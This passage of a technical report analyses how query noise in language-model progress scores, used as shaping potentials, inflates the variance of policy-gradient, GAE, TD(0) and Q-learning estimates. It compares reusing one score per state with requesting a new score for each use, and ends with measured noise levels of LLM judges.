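which is about 9.5 for γ = 0.9, 99.5 for γ = 0.99 and 999.5 for γ = 0.999. These values are all close to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. A designer who raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 so that the agent can plan further ahead also makes the noise in long returns ten times as large. Shorter episodes don't reach the limit. At γ = 0.99, c is 62.7 with 50 steps left and 86.0 with 100.

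Before the last step, each shaping reward has a noise variance of (1 + γ²)σ² under either scheme, so single rewards don't show how the schemes differ. With shared queries, though, the error that raises one reward lowers the next, and the two effects cancel when the discounted rewards are added to form the return.

### Advantages from GAE

The shaping reward for step l contains the error γεₗ₊₁ − ε'ₗ, which GAE weights by (γλ)ˡ instead of γˡ. The arrival score of a state belongs to one step and its departure score to the next, so the two now have different weights. For a long episode, the noise in the advantage is

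N = −ε'₀ + γ(ε₁ − λε'₁) + γ(γλ)(ε₂ − λε'₂) + γ(γλ)²(ε₃ − λε'₃) + …

With shared queries, each bracket shrinks to (1 − λ)ε. Squaring the weights and adding them up gives

c = 1 + γ²(1 − λ)²/(1 − γ²λ²).

With separate queries, each bracket has variance (1 + λ²)σ², and the sum simplifies to

c = (1 + γ²)/(1 − γ²λ²).

The table gives the values for both kinds of estimate. The columns for GAE assume a long episode.

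| γ | Full return, shared | Full return, separate, H = 50 | Full return, separate, long episode | GAE, λ = 0.95, shared | GAE, λ = 0.95, separate | GAE, λ = 0, either scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1.01 | 6.7 | 1.81 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 62.7 | 99.5 | 1.02 | 17.1 | 1.98 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 94.3 | 999.5 | 1.03 | 20.1 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 99 | no limit | 1.03 | 20.5 | 2.00 |

Lowering λ reduces noise when the queries are separate, because the errors of distant states count for less. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier falls from 99.5 for full returns to 50.3 at λ = 0.99, 17.1 at λ = 0.95 and 9.6 at λ = 0.9. With shared queries, lowering λ adds noise because the two uses of a score no longer cancel completely. The increase is negligible for λ between 0.9 and 0.99, the range that worked best for Schulman and colleagues.

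At λ = 0 the schemes coincide, because the estimate contains only one shaping reward. That reward is computed from the departure score of the current state and the arrival score of the next. No state appears twice, so reusing scores would make no difference.

With separate queries, λ = 0.95 also caps the multiplier at about 20 for any discount factor. This cap may be why a program with this flaw can still learn.

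*Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation (2025)* proves that in advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method with a critic, adding Gaussian noise to the rewards raises the variance of both the critic's outputs and the advantages. The paper adds this noise deliberately to make the agent explore more. The multiplier c counts only the harm from noise, not any benefit from added exploration.

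### What a cache does before the critic has caught up

Once the critic has learned the fixed errors of cached scores, the multiplier is zero for every γ and λ. Before that, the effect of the errors depends on λ. With full returns (λ = 1), the error in the current state's score acts as a badly chosen baseline, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Averaged over the scores the cache might have contained, it still adds a variance of σ² to each advantage, as a shared query would.

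With λ below 1, the cached errors of later states also enter the advantage, and which later states the agent reaches depends on its action. Suppose the cached score of one state is 0.1 too high, every other score is right and γ is 0.99. An action that leads to this state looks better than it is, by 0.099 at λ = 0 and by only 0.005 at λ = 0.95. This error is a bias rather than variance, so more episodes do not shrink it while the critic stays the same. Only the critic's learning removes it.

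How soon that happens depends on how often the agent returns to the same states. A neural network has to fit the errors with the same parameters it uses for everything else, and unrelated errors in neighbouring states are hard to fit. In a task with camera images, the agent may never see the same state twice. If so, every cache lookup fails, the program requests a new score each time, and the noise is the same as with a shared query.

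### From advantages to the gradient

If ψₜ is the gradient of log π(aₜ | sₜ) and Nₜ is the noise in the advantage at step t, the noise in the whole-episode gradient is the sum of ψₜNₜ over all steps.

The noises at different steps can be strongly correlated. With separate queries and full returns, an error near the end of the episode enters the return of every earlier step. The variance of the sum therefore has a term for each step and a cross term for each pair of steps:

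Σₜ E‖ψₜ‖² Var(Nₜ) + 2 Σₜ<ᵤ E[ψₜ · ψᵤ] E[NₜNᵤ].

The cross terms are zero. Just before the agent acts at the later step u, ψₜ is already fixed and ψᵤ averages to zero over the policy's actions, so their product also averages to zero. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument to bound the variance of ordinary policy gradients.

The remaining term at each step is the product of the size of ψₜ and the variance of the advantage. *From Outcomes to Actions (2026)*, a paper on training language agents for long tasks, splits the variance of ordinary gradient estimates in the same way. That split requires assuming that the return is unrelated to ψₜ, which cannot be quite true if the agent is to learn anything. The split is exact for query noise because the noise is independent of the action.

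Let C be the average of ‖ψₜ‖², and take it to be the same at every step. An episode of H steps contains one step with H steps left, one with H − 1 left and so on down to 1. At γ = 1 with full returns, the noise added to the gradient is

- shared queries: Cσ²(1 + 1 + … + 1) = Cσ²H
- separate queries: Cσ²[1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2H − 1)] = Cσ²H².

For 50 steps, the separate queries add 50 times as much noise variance as the shared ones. Discounting slows the growth of this variance with episode length. At γ = 0.99, the factor for separate queries falls from H² = 2,500 to about 1,840. Once episodes are much longer than the effective horizon, each further step adds about 99.5 to the factor. With λ = 0.95 as well, the factor for 50 steps is about 720.

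These figures assume that each action's weight counts only the rewards that come after it. An algorithm can also weight every action by the return of the whole episode. Each of the H steps then has the full multiplier 2H − 1, so separate queries add Cσ²H(2H − 1), or nearly twice as much. Eric Jang (2026) explains in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, a correction to a podcast on language-model training, that past rewards do not depend on the current action, so including them only makes it harder to tell what the action achieved. With shared queries, the choice doesn't affect the noise, because the whole-episode return also contains a single error.

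Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, give an upper bound for a closely related case. They add independent zero-mean noise of variance σ_η² to every reward and study REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which weights actions by their returns. Over K episodes, the noise adds at most

σ_η²HW²/[K(1 − γ)²],

where W² is the average, over episodes, of the largest ‖ψₜ‖² in the episode. Separate queries fit this result with σ_η² = (1 + γ²)σ². The last reward has less noise than that, which the bound allows for.

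The bound is loose at high discount factors. With γ = 0.99 and long episodes, it is 199 times the noise given by the formula derived here, even if W² equals C. The difference comes from the cross terms, because Timor and colleagues bound each sum of gradients as if all the ψₜ could point in the same direction, whereas on average they are at right angles. Their theorem does not cover shared queries, because successive shaping rewards then contain the same error with opposite signs. Using it anyway would greatly overstate the noise.

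### Compared with the task's own variance

Whether a variance of Cσ²H² is large depends on how much the gradient already varies. Jang said on the podcast that the variance of language-model training grows quadratically with the length of the text, but withdrew the claim in the correction. A sum over T tokens has T variance terms and T(T − 1)/2 covariance terms, so quadratic growth is the worst case. For a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of the episode, Wei and colleagues prove a bound of CH, which rules out quadratic growth. Two papers on language models, *Agentic ESOpt (2026)* and *VL Norm (2025)*, find that variance grows linearly with the length of an episode or a response.

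If rewards accumulate over the episode, the standard bound grows as H³. One factor of H comes from summing the ψₜ, and two come from squaring a return that can grow as H. Noise from separate queries falls between the two cases. The errors are independent and partly cancel, so their sum grows only as the square root of H, and the gradient's variance grows as H².

The gradient variance of a sparse task grows linearly with the task length H. Separate queries add noise that grows quadratically with H, so noise makes up a larger share of the total variance in longer tasks. With shared queries, both parts grow linearly and the share stays the same.

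Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, receives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and uses p as its baseline. If success is only weakly related to the size of the ψₜ, the gradient variance without noise is about CHp(1 − p). Dividing the added noise by this gives

- shared queries: σ²/[p(1 − p)]
- separate queries: Hσ²/[p(1 − p)].

With p = 0.1, σ = 0.1 and H = 50, shared queries add about 11% to the variance. Separate queries add about 5.6 times the original variance, so the agent needs 6.6 times as many episodes for an equally precise gradient. At γ = 0.99, the noise adds slightly more relative to the original variance, 17% with shared queries and 6.4 times with separate ones, because discounting shrinks the reward at the end of the episode more than it shrinks the errors at earlier steps.

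The same noise adds proportionally more variance when the success rate p is low. At p = 0.5, it adds 4% of the original variance with shared queries and twice the original variance with separate ones. At p = 0.01, it adds an amount equal to the original variance with shared queries and about 50 times the original with separate ones. Without the noise, an agent that almost never succeeds has gradients with little variance, because almost every episode returns zero. Designers turn to shaping for exactly these tasks.

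A good critic also increases the noise's share of the variance. The constant baseline p stays the same throughout the episode, whereas an accurate critic's estimate has already risen halfway through an attempt that is going well. The next table assumes that the critic is exact and that each of the 50 steps reveals, on average, an equal part of the outcome. It gives the added variance as a multiple of the variance without noise, for p = 0.1, σ = 0.1 and γ = 1.

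| Estimate | Shared queries | Separate queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full return, constant baseline p | 0.11 | 5.6 |
| Full return, exact critic | 0.22 | 10.9 |
| GAE with λ = 0.95, exact critic | 0.68 | 11.0 |

Replacing the baseline with an exact critic roughly doubles the relative noise, because the task's own variance halves and the query noise stays the same. Adding GAE with λ = 0.95 then cuts the noise and the task's variance by about the same factor if queries are separate, so the ratio hardly changes. If queries are shared, it cuts only the task's variance, because the error in the departure score has full weight at any λ. That error then makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. A multiplier near 1 is therefore a minor problem only while the rest of the estimate is fairly noisy.

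### Compared with the signal

An agent can tolerate a noisy gradient estimate as long as the true gradient is large. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) therefore divides the variance of the estimate by the squared length of the true gradient. At a ratio of 100, the agent has to average 100 episodes before the noise is as small as the signal.

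Han and Yang calculate this ratio exactly for linear control problems in which the policy adds Gaussian noise to its actions, and for some polynomial ones. In their examples, the ratio usually rises as the policy approaches the optimum. The gradient shrinks there, and REINFORCE estimates become very large because the best policy is deterministic. On a linear problem with 30 steps, training with exact gradients converged smoothly, while two common methods that use sampled gradients began to oscillate once the ratio was large. On a quadratic problem, a single inaccurate step near the optimum made the policy collapse.

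These results concern REINFORCE without a baseline or noisy scores, but the same mechanism applies to query noise. Return to the agent that chooses between two actions worth 0.4 and 0.2, and let q be its probability of choosing the better one. The true gradient is 0.2q(1 − q), and a shared query with σ = 0.1 adds a variance of 0.01q(1 − q). The query noise alone then contributes

0.01q(1 − q)/[0.2q(1 − q)]² = 0.25/[q(1 − q)]

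to the noise-to-signal ratio. That is 1 when the agent chooses at random, 2.8 when it chooses the better action 90% of the time and 25 when it does so 99% of the time. The model's scores are no worse late in training, but the agent has less left to learn from each episode, and the same error hides more of it.

For a Gaussian policy, the absolute noise also grows, because the average ‖ψₜ‖² is inversely proportional to the variance of the policy's actions. Halving the actions' standard deviation multiplies C, and therefore the query noise in the gradient, by four.

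As the horizon H grows, the task's own variance can grow much faster than the variance from query noise. In the linear problems, Han and Yang find that the variance stays bounded if disturbances die out, grows roughly polynomially if they persist, and grows exponentially if the system amplifies them. Query noise does not enter the system's state, so the dynamics cannot amplify it. If the errors are independent and γ = 1, the variance it adds grows at most as H². Query noise may therefore be a minor problem in an unstable system, although learning is then difficult for other reasons.

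Wei and colleagues measured a similar ratio, which they call the noise scale, on two simulated control tasks with a single reward at the end. They used the advantages of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and compares each episode's reward with the average over a group of episodes from the same start. As the horizon rose from 5 to 200 steps, the noise scale grew from 13 to 533 on Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole, and from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah, a running robot. This growth is close to linear, since the noise scales grew by factors of 41 and 28 while the horizon grew by a factor of 40.

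They also work out what the noise scale ν means for an update based on B episodes. For an unbiased estimate, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true gradient is approximately

1/√(1 + ν/B),

where 1 means that the directions agree and 0 that they are at right angles. On HalfCheetah, the predictions of the general formula, which also covers biased estimates, differed from the measured cosines by a median of only 0.003.

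If a batch has as many episodes as the noise scale, then ν/B = 1 and the formula gives a cosine of 0.71. In the example with p = 0.1, shared queries raise the variance by 11%, which lowers the cosine to 0.69. Separate queries multiply the variance by 6.6, which lowers the cosine to 0.36. The update then still points uphill on average, but most of its length is in irrelevant directions. Restoring the original cosine would require a batch 6.6 times as large.

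### Correlated errors

Independent errors are a convenient assumption, and language models may break it in several ways. Some kinds of correlation make the noise smaller. If the arrival and departure scores of a state have correlation ρ, the difference between them has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ², and the multiplier for full returns with separate queries becomes

c = 1 + 2(1 − ρ)(γ² + γ⁴ + … + γ^(2(H−1))).

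For γ = 0.99 and long episodes, this is 99.5 at ρ = 0, 50.3 at ρ = 0.5 and 10.9 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1 the two scores always agree, so the result is the same as with a shared query. Even at ρ = 0.9, the noise variance is about ten times that of a single reused score.

Errors can also be similar across different states. In the extreme case, the model is generous throughout one episode and harsh throughout the next, for example because the program picks a new wording of the prompt for each episode. Every score in an episode then has the same error e. Full returns still contain −e, so c stays at 1. With GAE, the errors of later states offset the current one, and far from the end of the episode

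c = [(1 − γ)/(1 − γλ)]²,

which is about 0.03 for γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. The offsetting is weaker in the last 20 steps or so, and on the final move c is 1 again, because the terminal potential has no error that could cancel e.

*Relative Value Learning (2026)* studies the same kind of disturbance in value estimates, where every estimate in a trajectory is shifted by the same amount. This offset leaves the expected gradient unchanged but adds a variance term that grows with the square of the offset. A small offset can happen to work as a useful baseline, but a large enough one always makes the gradient estimate worse.

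An error in the difference between arrival and departure scores is damaging when it lasts for a whole episode. Suppose the program uses slightly different prompts for the two scores, and the gap between them is a random amount d that has mean zero but stays the same throughout the episode. The gap adds up over the steps instead of partly cancelling. At γ = 1, the return contains (H − 1)d, and the noise in the whole-episode gradient grows as H³/3. With 50 steps left, a gap with a standard deviation of only 0.01, too small to notice in a single pair of scores, adds a variance of 0.24 to the return, which is about the largest possible variance of a 0/1 reward.

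Unequal noise across states matters less. With full returns, each state's own variance replaces σ² in the sum, so the states the agent reaches soonest count most. The gradient formula is then only approximate, because the agent's actions affect how noisy later scores are and the cross terms may not be exactly zero.

### A noisy score where an episode is cut off

All the multipliers so far assume that the terminal potential is exactly zero. If a program instead uses the model's score for the state where a time limit ends the episode, the return gains the term γᴴ(Φ(s_H) + ε_H). The average score Φ(s_H) can change the best policy, as explained earlier, and the error ε_H raises the multiplier for shared queries from 1 to 1 + γ^(2H).

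Some programs keep the last score because they treat the time limit as an interruption and add the critic's estimate of the return that would have followed. In the shaped task, a well-trained critic estimates V(s_H) − Φ(s_H). Adding this to the return cancels the average score, Φ(s_H), and correctly leaves the value of the original task, V(s_H). It doesn't cancel ε_H, because the critic can't predict the error of a particular query.

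The leftover error is small for actions long before the cut-off and almost as large as the departure error for those just before it. Unlike the departure errors, it is shared by all the steps of the episode, but this makes no difference to the gradient on average because the cross terms are zero here too. For an episode of 50 steps with γ = 0.99 and full returns, the leftover error raises the noise that shared queries add to the gradient from 50Cσ² to about 81Cσ². Without discounting, that noise doubles to 100Cσ², which is still far below the 2,500Cσ² from separate queries. An algorithm that cuts long episodes into shorter pieces for training adds one leftover error for each piece, so cutting more often increases this noise even though each return covers fewer steps.

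## What does the noise do to temporal-difference learning?

The noise multipliers so far describe a single estimate made with a fixed critic. But the critic learns from the same noisy rewards, and each update uses estimates that contain earlier errors. Q-learning is even more vulnerable to this noise, because the agent chooses its actions using only such estimates.

TD(0), which is temporal-difference learning with λ = 0, changes one value after every move. When the agent goes from s to s' and receives the reward r, the update is

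V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s') − V(s)],

where the step size α sets how far the value moves towards its new target. Noisy shaping adds the shaping reward γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the bracket, along with an error γε − ε' from the arrival score for s' and the departure score for s. As noted earlier, this error has variance (1 + γ²)σ² whether queries are shared or separate.

For σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the noise in one update has a standard deviation of 0.14. If the potential rises from 0 to 1 over 50 steps, it gains 0.02 per step, so the noise is about seven times as large as the gain.

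### One state that returns to itself

Singh and Dayan (1998) derived exact formulas for the bias and variance of value estimates stored in a table in *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves for Temporal Difference Learning*. Such formulas can also be derived for query noise in the simplest possible task, which has one state, one action that always leads back to that state, and a constant reward. The derivation in this report assumes independent errors of equal variance.

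Let eₜ be the error in the value estimate after t updates. Each update gives

eₜ₊₁ = a eₜ + α(γεₜ₊₁ − ε'ₜ), with a = 1 − α(1 − γ).

With separate queries, the noise in each update is independent of everything before it. The variance v of the estimate therefore settles where v = a²v + α²(1 + γ²)σ², which gives

v = α(1 + γ²)σ²/[(1 − γ)(2 − α(1 − γ))].

With shared queries, ε'ₜ = εₜ, so every error enters twice. It adds αγε on arrival. At the next update this shrinks to aαγε and the departure score subtracts αε, which leaves −α(1 − γ)(1 + αγ)ε. The remainder then shrinks by the factor a at each later update. Adding up the squared weights gives

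v = α²σ²[γ² + (1 − γ)²(1 + αγ)²/(1 − a²)]

= ασ²[(1 − γ) + 2γα]/[2 − α(1 − γ)].

For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the variance is about 9.9σ² with separate queries and 0.01σ² with shared ones.

A score that is 0.1 too high raises the value estimate by 0.0099 when the program arrives at a state. If the program reuses that score when it leaves, the next update lowers the estimate by 0.01, which cancels almost all of the error. If it asks the language model for a new score instead, the new score has its own unrelated error and the 0.0099 remains. Because the estimate is part of its own target, this error shrinks by only 0.1% per update. It takes about 690 updates to halve, and new scores add hundreds of other errors in that time.

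### Accuracy costs time

A smaller step size reduces the noise, but it also slows the correction of a wrong starting value. For γ = 0.99:

| Step size α | Updates to halve an initial error | Variance, separate queries | Variance, shared queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 690 | 9.9σ² | 0.010σ² |
| 0.01 | 6,900 | 0.99σ² | 0.00015σ² |
| 0.001 | 69,000 | 0.099σ² | 0.000006σ² |

With separate queries, cutting the variance by a factor of ten takes ten times as many updates. Matching the accuracy that shared queries reach at α = 0.1 would require a step size of about 0.0001. At that step size, halving an initial error would take about 660,000 updates.

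More generally, a standard error of η in the value estimate requires a step size of about (1 − γ)η²/σ². The estimate then needs on the order of

σ²/[(1 − γ)²η²]

updates to forget its starting value. For σ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, that is 40,000. Without query noise, this deterministic task would allow α = 1, and 100 updates would do.

Long horizons also restrict the step size for other reasons. *Fast and Robust Convergence Rate for TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves a rate that is optimal in the number of updates for constant step sizes below 2(1 − γ)/(1 + γ)², which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. TD(0) can still converge with larger step sizes, but the paper gives a different guarantee for them.

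Another option is to keep α fixed and average the successive estimates. *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2024) shows that averaging removes the variance in the long run but can leave a bias of order α. In the one-state task this bias is zero, because the noise is simply added to the target.

Even with averaging, separate queries still give much noisier estimates than shared ones. According to *Rates of Convergence in the Central Limit Theorem for Markov Chains* (2024), the error of averaged TD estimates depends mainly on the running sum of the noise. In the one-state task, consecutive noise terms in this sum nearly cancel when queries are shared, so for large n the average of n estimates has a variance of about σ²/n, compared with about 19,800σ²/n for separate queries.

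### With several states, only part of the noise cancels

The one-state task makes shared queries look better than they would in a larger table, because both uses of a score change the same value. In a larger table, they change different values. When the agent arrives in a state, the error ε in that state's score changes the previous state's value by αγε. When the agent leaves, the same error changes the scored state's own value by −αε. The two changes nearly cancel in the sum over the table, but not in each entry.

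Suppose there are ten states and every move leads to one of them at random. For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, a small-step approximation gives each value a variance of about 1.08σ² with separate queries and 0.09σ² with shared ones. About 0.99σ² of the 1.08σ² is an error common to all ten values. The remaining 0.09σ² is from differences between states, and sharing the scores does not reduce it.

The effect of the common error depends on how the agent uses the critic. If every value is too high by e, each TD error changes by only γe − e, or −0.01e at γ = 0.99, which barely affects an agent that judges actions by single TD errors. If the agent uses full returns instead, the critic serves as a baseline, and the common error adds its full variance to the estimate.

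Shared queries reduce the error in individual state values more when the agent visits states in a fixed order. Suppose state B always follows state A. If B's score is too high, the error raises A's value when the agent arrives at B and lowers B's value when the agent leaves. B's lower value then reduces A's value in later episodes, and over many updates the two effects on A cancel.

### Replay separates errors that would have cancelled

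Many Q-learning programs learn from random samples of a replay buffer. Even if the shaping rewards for entering and leaving a state used the same score, their errors are stored in two separate moves. The program may replay those moves thousands of updates apart, or replay one and not the other.

In the one-state task, updating on single moves drawn at random from a large buffer brings the variance back up to about 9.9σ² around the value implied by the whole buffer. Averaging 32 draws per update lowers it to 0.31σ², which is still about 30 times the variance of updates made in order. The errors still cancel if the program replays whole episodes. They also cancel if the program uses every stored move equally often and averages the estimates, because the sum of the errors doesn't depend on their order.

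A stored error also repeats each time the agent replays the move. If the buffer holds only four examples of an action, their departure errors shift its estimated value by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ/2. More replay makes the agent fit that shift more closely, and only new examples average it out.

If the language model scores both states again at every replay, the errors don't become fixed, but each update contains two new independent errors. Storing one score per state and recomputing the rewards from those scores avoids both problems.

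A systematic change in the potential does more damage than query noise because it does not average out. Suppose two actions both end the episode with a reward of 0.5. The agent mostly tried the first when the starting state's potential was 0.2, and the second after that potential had risen to 0.6. The stored shaped rewards are 0.3 and −0.1, so the agent prefers the first action, although the two are equally good.

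Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for a buffer of 5,000 episodes in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their language model turns an operator's instruction into weights for five hand-written progress measures, and the weighted sum is the potential. They argue that stale rewards mix inconsistent objectives, make the TD targets noisier and leave potentials uncancelled within each episode.

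The last of these mechanisms cannot explain their main result, a fall in success from 74.4% to 15.2% on one task. The program requested new weights only between episodes, so the potential was fixed within each episode and the intermediate terms cancelled. Conflicts between stored episodes remain a plausible cause, but the instructions also changed during training, so the result does not isolate the effect of query noise.

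### How the theoretical bounds depend on the horizon

The results below assume a simulator that can produce a sample from any state on demand, so they leave out the difficulty of exploring.

*Bias-Variance Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates* (Kearns and Singh, 2000) gave the first rigorous bounds on how the error of TD methods falls with experience. *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning* (Pananjady and Wainwright, 2019) separated noise in the rewards from randomness in the state transitions. *Is Temporal Difference Learning Optimal?* (Khamaru, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) made the bounds depend on the structure of the task. The most recent treatment, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), assumes that the rewards are known exactly.

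The table gives the samples per state needed for an error of at most η, leaving out constants and logarithms. The rewards have an average size of at most 1, and σᵣ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single reward.

| Result | What is random | Samples per state |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Singh | Rewards and moves | 1/[(1 − γ)²η²] in each phase |
| Pananjady and Wainwright | Rewards | σᵣ²/[(1 − γ)²η²] |
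| Pananjady and Wainwright | Moves | 1/[(1 − γ)³η²] |
| Khamaru and colleagues | Rewards | At most σᵣ²/[(1 − γ)²η²], often fewer |
| Chen and colleagues, TD(0) | Moves | 1/[(1 − γ)³η²] |

The second row agrees with the one-state calculation. Pananjady and Wainwright note that for a single state with independent reward noise, no method can do better, even one that knows how the agent moves. So when the queries are separate, TD(0) with a well-chosen step size is close to the best possible.

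The larger power of 1/(1 − γ) for random moves might suggest that query noise is a minor problem at long horizons. But that row is a worst case, in which values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). A sparse task with a single reward of 1 has values between 0 and 1. For such cases, Pananjady and Wainwright give a bound in which both kinds of noise have the same factor:

(ϑ + σᵣ)/(1 − γ),

divided by the square root of the number of samples. Here ϑ is the largest standard deviation of the next state's value.

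In the earlier 50-step task with a 10% success rate, each step reveals about a fiftieth of the outcome's variance of 0.09, so ϑ is about 0.04. Separate queries with σ = 0.1 give σᵣ = 0.14. The query noise is more than three times as large as ϑ, whatever the discount factor.

Khamaru and colleagues replace the factor 1/(1 − γ) for reward noise with one that depends on how often the agent revisits states. In the one-state task, the same reward error counts again on every visit, so the factor is the full 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. On a long path without repeated states, the errors are independent and partly cancel, which lowers the factor to 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 7. Squaring this factor and multiplying by σᵣ² = (1 + γ²)σ² gives 99.5σ², exactly the same multiplier of σ² as for full returns with separate queries.

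They also show that averaged TD(0) reaches their lower bound as the number of samples goes to infinity, but not always with realistic sample sizes. In simulations of a two-state process with noiseless rewards, its error grew faster with the horizon than the bound did, even with about 8/(1 − γ)³ samples. A modified method came within logarithmic factors of the bound. It computes each sampled target twice, once with the current values and once with older reference values, and uses the difference. The reward is the same in both targets, so it cancels. Reward noise then enters only through an average over many samples, which the method computes separately.

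None of these bounds accounts for the cancellation from shared queries. Kearns and Singh, for example, study TD(k), which adds up k rewards before using a value estimate. In each phase the method averages n new trajectories from every state. With probability at least 1 − p, the largest error Δₜ after phase t satisfies

Δₜ ≤ [(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)]√(3 log(k/p)/n) + γᵏΔₜ₋₁.

The first term is the noise, which grows with k, and the second is the old error, which shrinks with k. Learning with longer sums is therefore faster but settles at a larger error. With repeated updates, the bound approaches √(3 log(k/p)/n)/(1 − γ). The bound for TD(λ) also has a limit proportional to 1/(1 − γ) for every λ.

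The proof limits the error in each of the k rewards separately and then adds the limits, so errors with opposite signs count in full. Applying the same phased method to the one-state task gives a different picture. Worked out here for query noise alone at γ = 0.99, the variance settles at these values:

| Rewards per update, k | Separate queries | Shared queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5σ²/n | 99.5σ²/n |
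| 10 | 99.5σ²/n | 10.0σ²/n |
| 100 | 99.5σ²/n | 1.3σ²/n |

At k = 1, sharing has no effect because each trajectory is new and no score appears twice. As k grows, the intermediate errors cancel within each sum. Learning with longer sums is then faster and settles at a smaller error, at least as far as query noise is concerned. With separate queries, the extra noise in a longer sum exactly offsets the weaker influence of earlier errors.

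### Q-learning turns noise into bias

As mentioned earlier, the maximum in Q-learning's target is biased upwards when the estimates are noisy. To see by how much, suppose two actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation τ. The larger of two numbers is their mean plus half the distance between them. That distance averages 2τ/√π, so the maximum is too high by

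τ/√π ≈ 0.56τ

on average. With ten equal actions, the excess is about 1.54τ.

This excess enters the next target and spreads to earlier states. If every state has the same excess b, the action values settle too high by γb/(1 − γ), or 99b at γ = 0.99.

In a version of the one-state task with two actions, the agent chooses between them at random. With α = 0.1, the two action values each vary around a common level with a standard deviation of about 0.32σ, so b is about 0.18σ. The values end up about 18σ too high, which is 1.8 for σ = 0.1, although the potential spans only 0 to 1.

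Shared queries do not help here. The arrival error affects the value of the action the agent has just taken, and the departure error affects the value of the action it takes next. The errors nearly cancel if the two actions are the same, but push their values further apart if they differ. When the agent chooses at random, the spread is on average the same as with separate queries. A cached score avoids this lasting bias because its error is fixed.

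Overestimated values change the agent's choices only if some are overestimated more than others. This can happen because the bias depends on the number of similar actions in a state and on how noisy the scores are. Scores near the middle of the range can vary most, so the agent can overvalue states about which the language model is uncertain. The bias is proportional to the square root of the step size α, so halving the bias takes a step size a quarter as large and about four times as many updates.

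Even without reward noise, the maximum makes learning more expensive. Chen and colleagues show that Q-learning needs at most about

1/[(1 − γ)⁴η²]

samples for each state and action, up to logarithms. They extend a result from *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) to a wider range of errors. The fourth power is not an artefact of the proof, because a task with four states and two actions forces Q-learning to need that many. The best possible methods need only the third power, as does TD(0) when there is a single action. At γ = 0.99 the gap is a factor of about 100, and a common explanation, which Chen and colleagues also discuss, is overestimation by the maximum. In their analysis the errors come only from random moves. Query noise adds to the same errors, including in deterministic tasks, where Q-learning would otherwise have no sampling noise at all.

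## How noisy are language models as potential functions?

The formulas so far take the query noise σ as given, and most of the examples set it to 0.1. Measurements from 2026 put it at about 0.04 to 0.07 for models that grade text. These models also make larger errors that don't change from query to query, which the formulas do not cover.

### Separating noise from other errors

Suppose the true progress in some state is 0.5, and a program asks a model for six scores, three with each of two equivalent prompts:

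- prompt A: 0.60, 0.65, 0.70
- prompt B: 0.75, 0.80, 0.85

The scores under each prompt have a standard deviation of 0.05, which is the query noise. The two averages, 0.65 and 0.80, differ by more than this noise would explain, so part of the error depends on the wording. The overall average is 0.725, and the remaining gap of about 0.225 would persist no matter how many times the program queried the model.

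In general, a score is the sum of four parts:

score = T(s) + B(s) + D(s, p) + ε,

where T(s) is the true progress, B(s) is an error that repeats every time, D(s, p) depends on the prompt p or on the order in which it presents things, and ε is the query noise. The variance of repeated scores for one state and one prompt estimates σ². The variance between prompt averages, minus σ²/k for k repeats per prompt, estimates the variance of D. Repetition cannot reveal B, because finding it requires knowing the true progress.

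If the prompt never changes, B and D are part of Φ(s), so they don't change the best policy. If the program draws a new prompt for each query, D acts as additional noise. Using one prompt when the agent arrives at a state and another when it leaves stops the shaping rewards from telescoping, as described earlier.

### How much scores vary on repetition

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese school essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, was 0.7. The last column of the table converts the results to a scale from 0 to 1.

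| Source of variation | Variance | Standard deviation, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same essay, repeated | 1,877 | 0.043 |
| How strict a model is overall | 4,048 | 0.064 |
| How a model rates a particular essay | 3,471 | 0.059 |
| How a model rates a particular essay topic | 245 | 0.016 |

Only the first row is query noise. The other three rows add up to about four times its variance, and they exclude any error that all 12 models share. Strictness matters little for shaping because it shifts every potential by roughly the same amount. A model's tendency to overrate or underrate a particular essay matters more, because the equivalent error in a potential makes one state look better than another.

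Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 1 to collect 50 scores for each of two answers to 29 questions. On a scale from 1 to 10, repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.60, which is 0.60/9 = 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was above 9, which left little room for upward variation, so mediocre answers might have produced more noise.

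If these values carry over from text to the states of a task, the earlier examples overstate the noise. In the 50-step task with a 10% success rate, shared queries would add 2% to 5% to the gradient's variance instead of 11%. Separate queries would add 1.0 to 2.5 times the original variance instead of 5.6 times.

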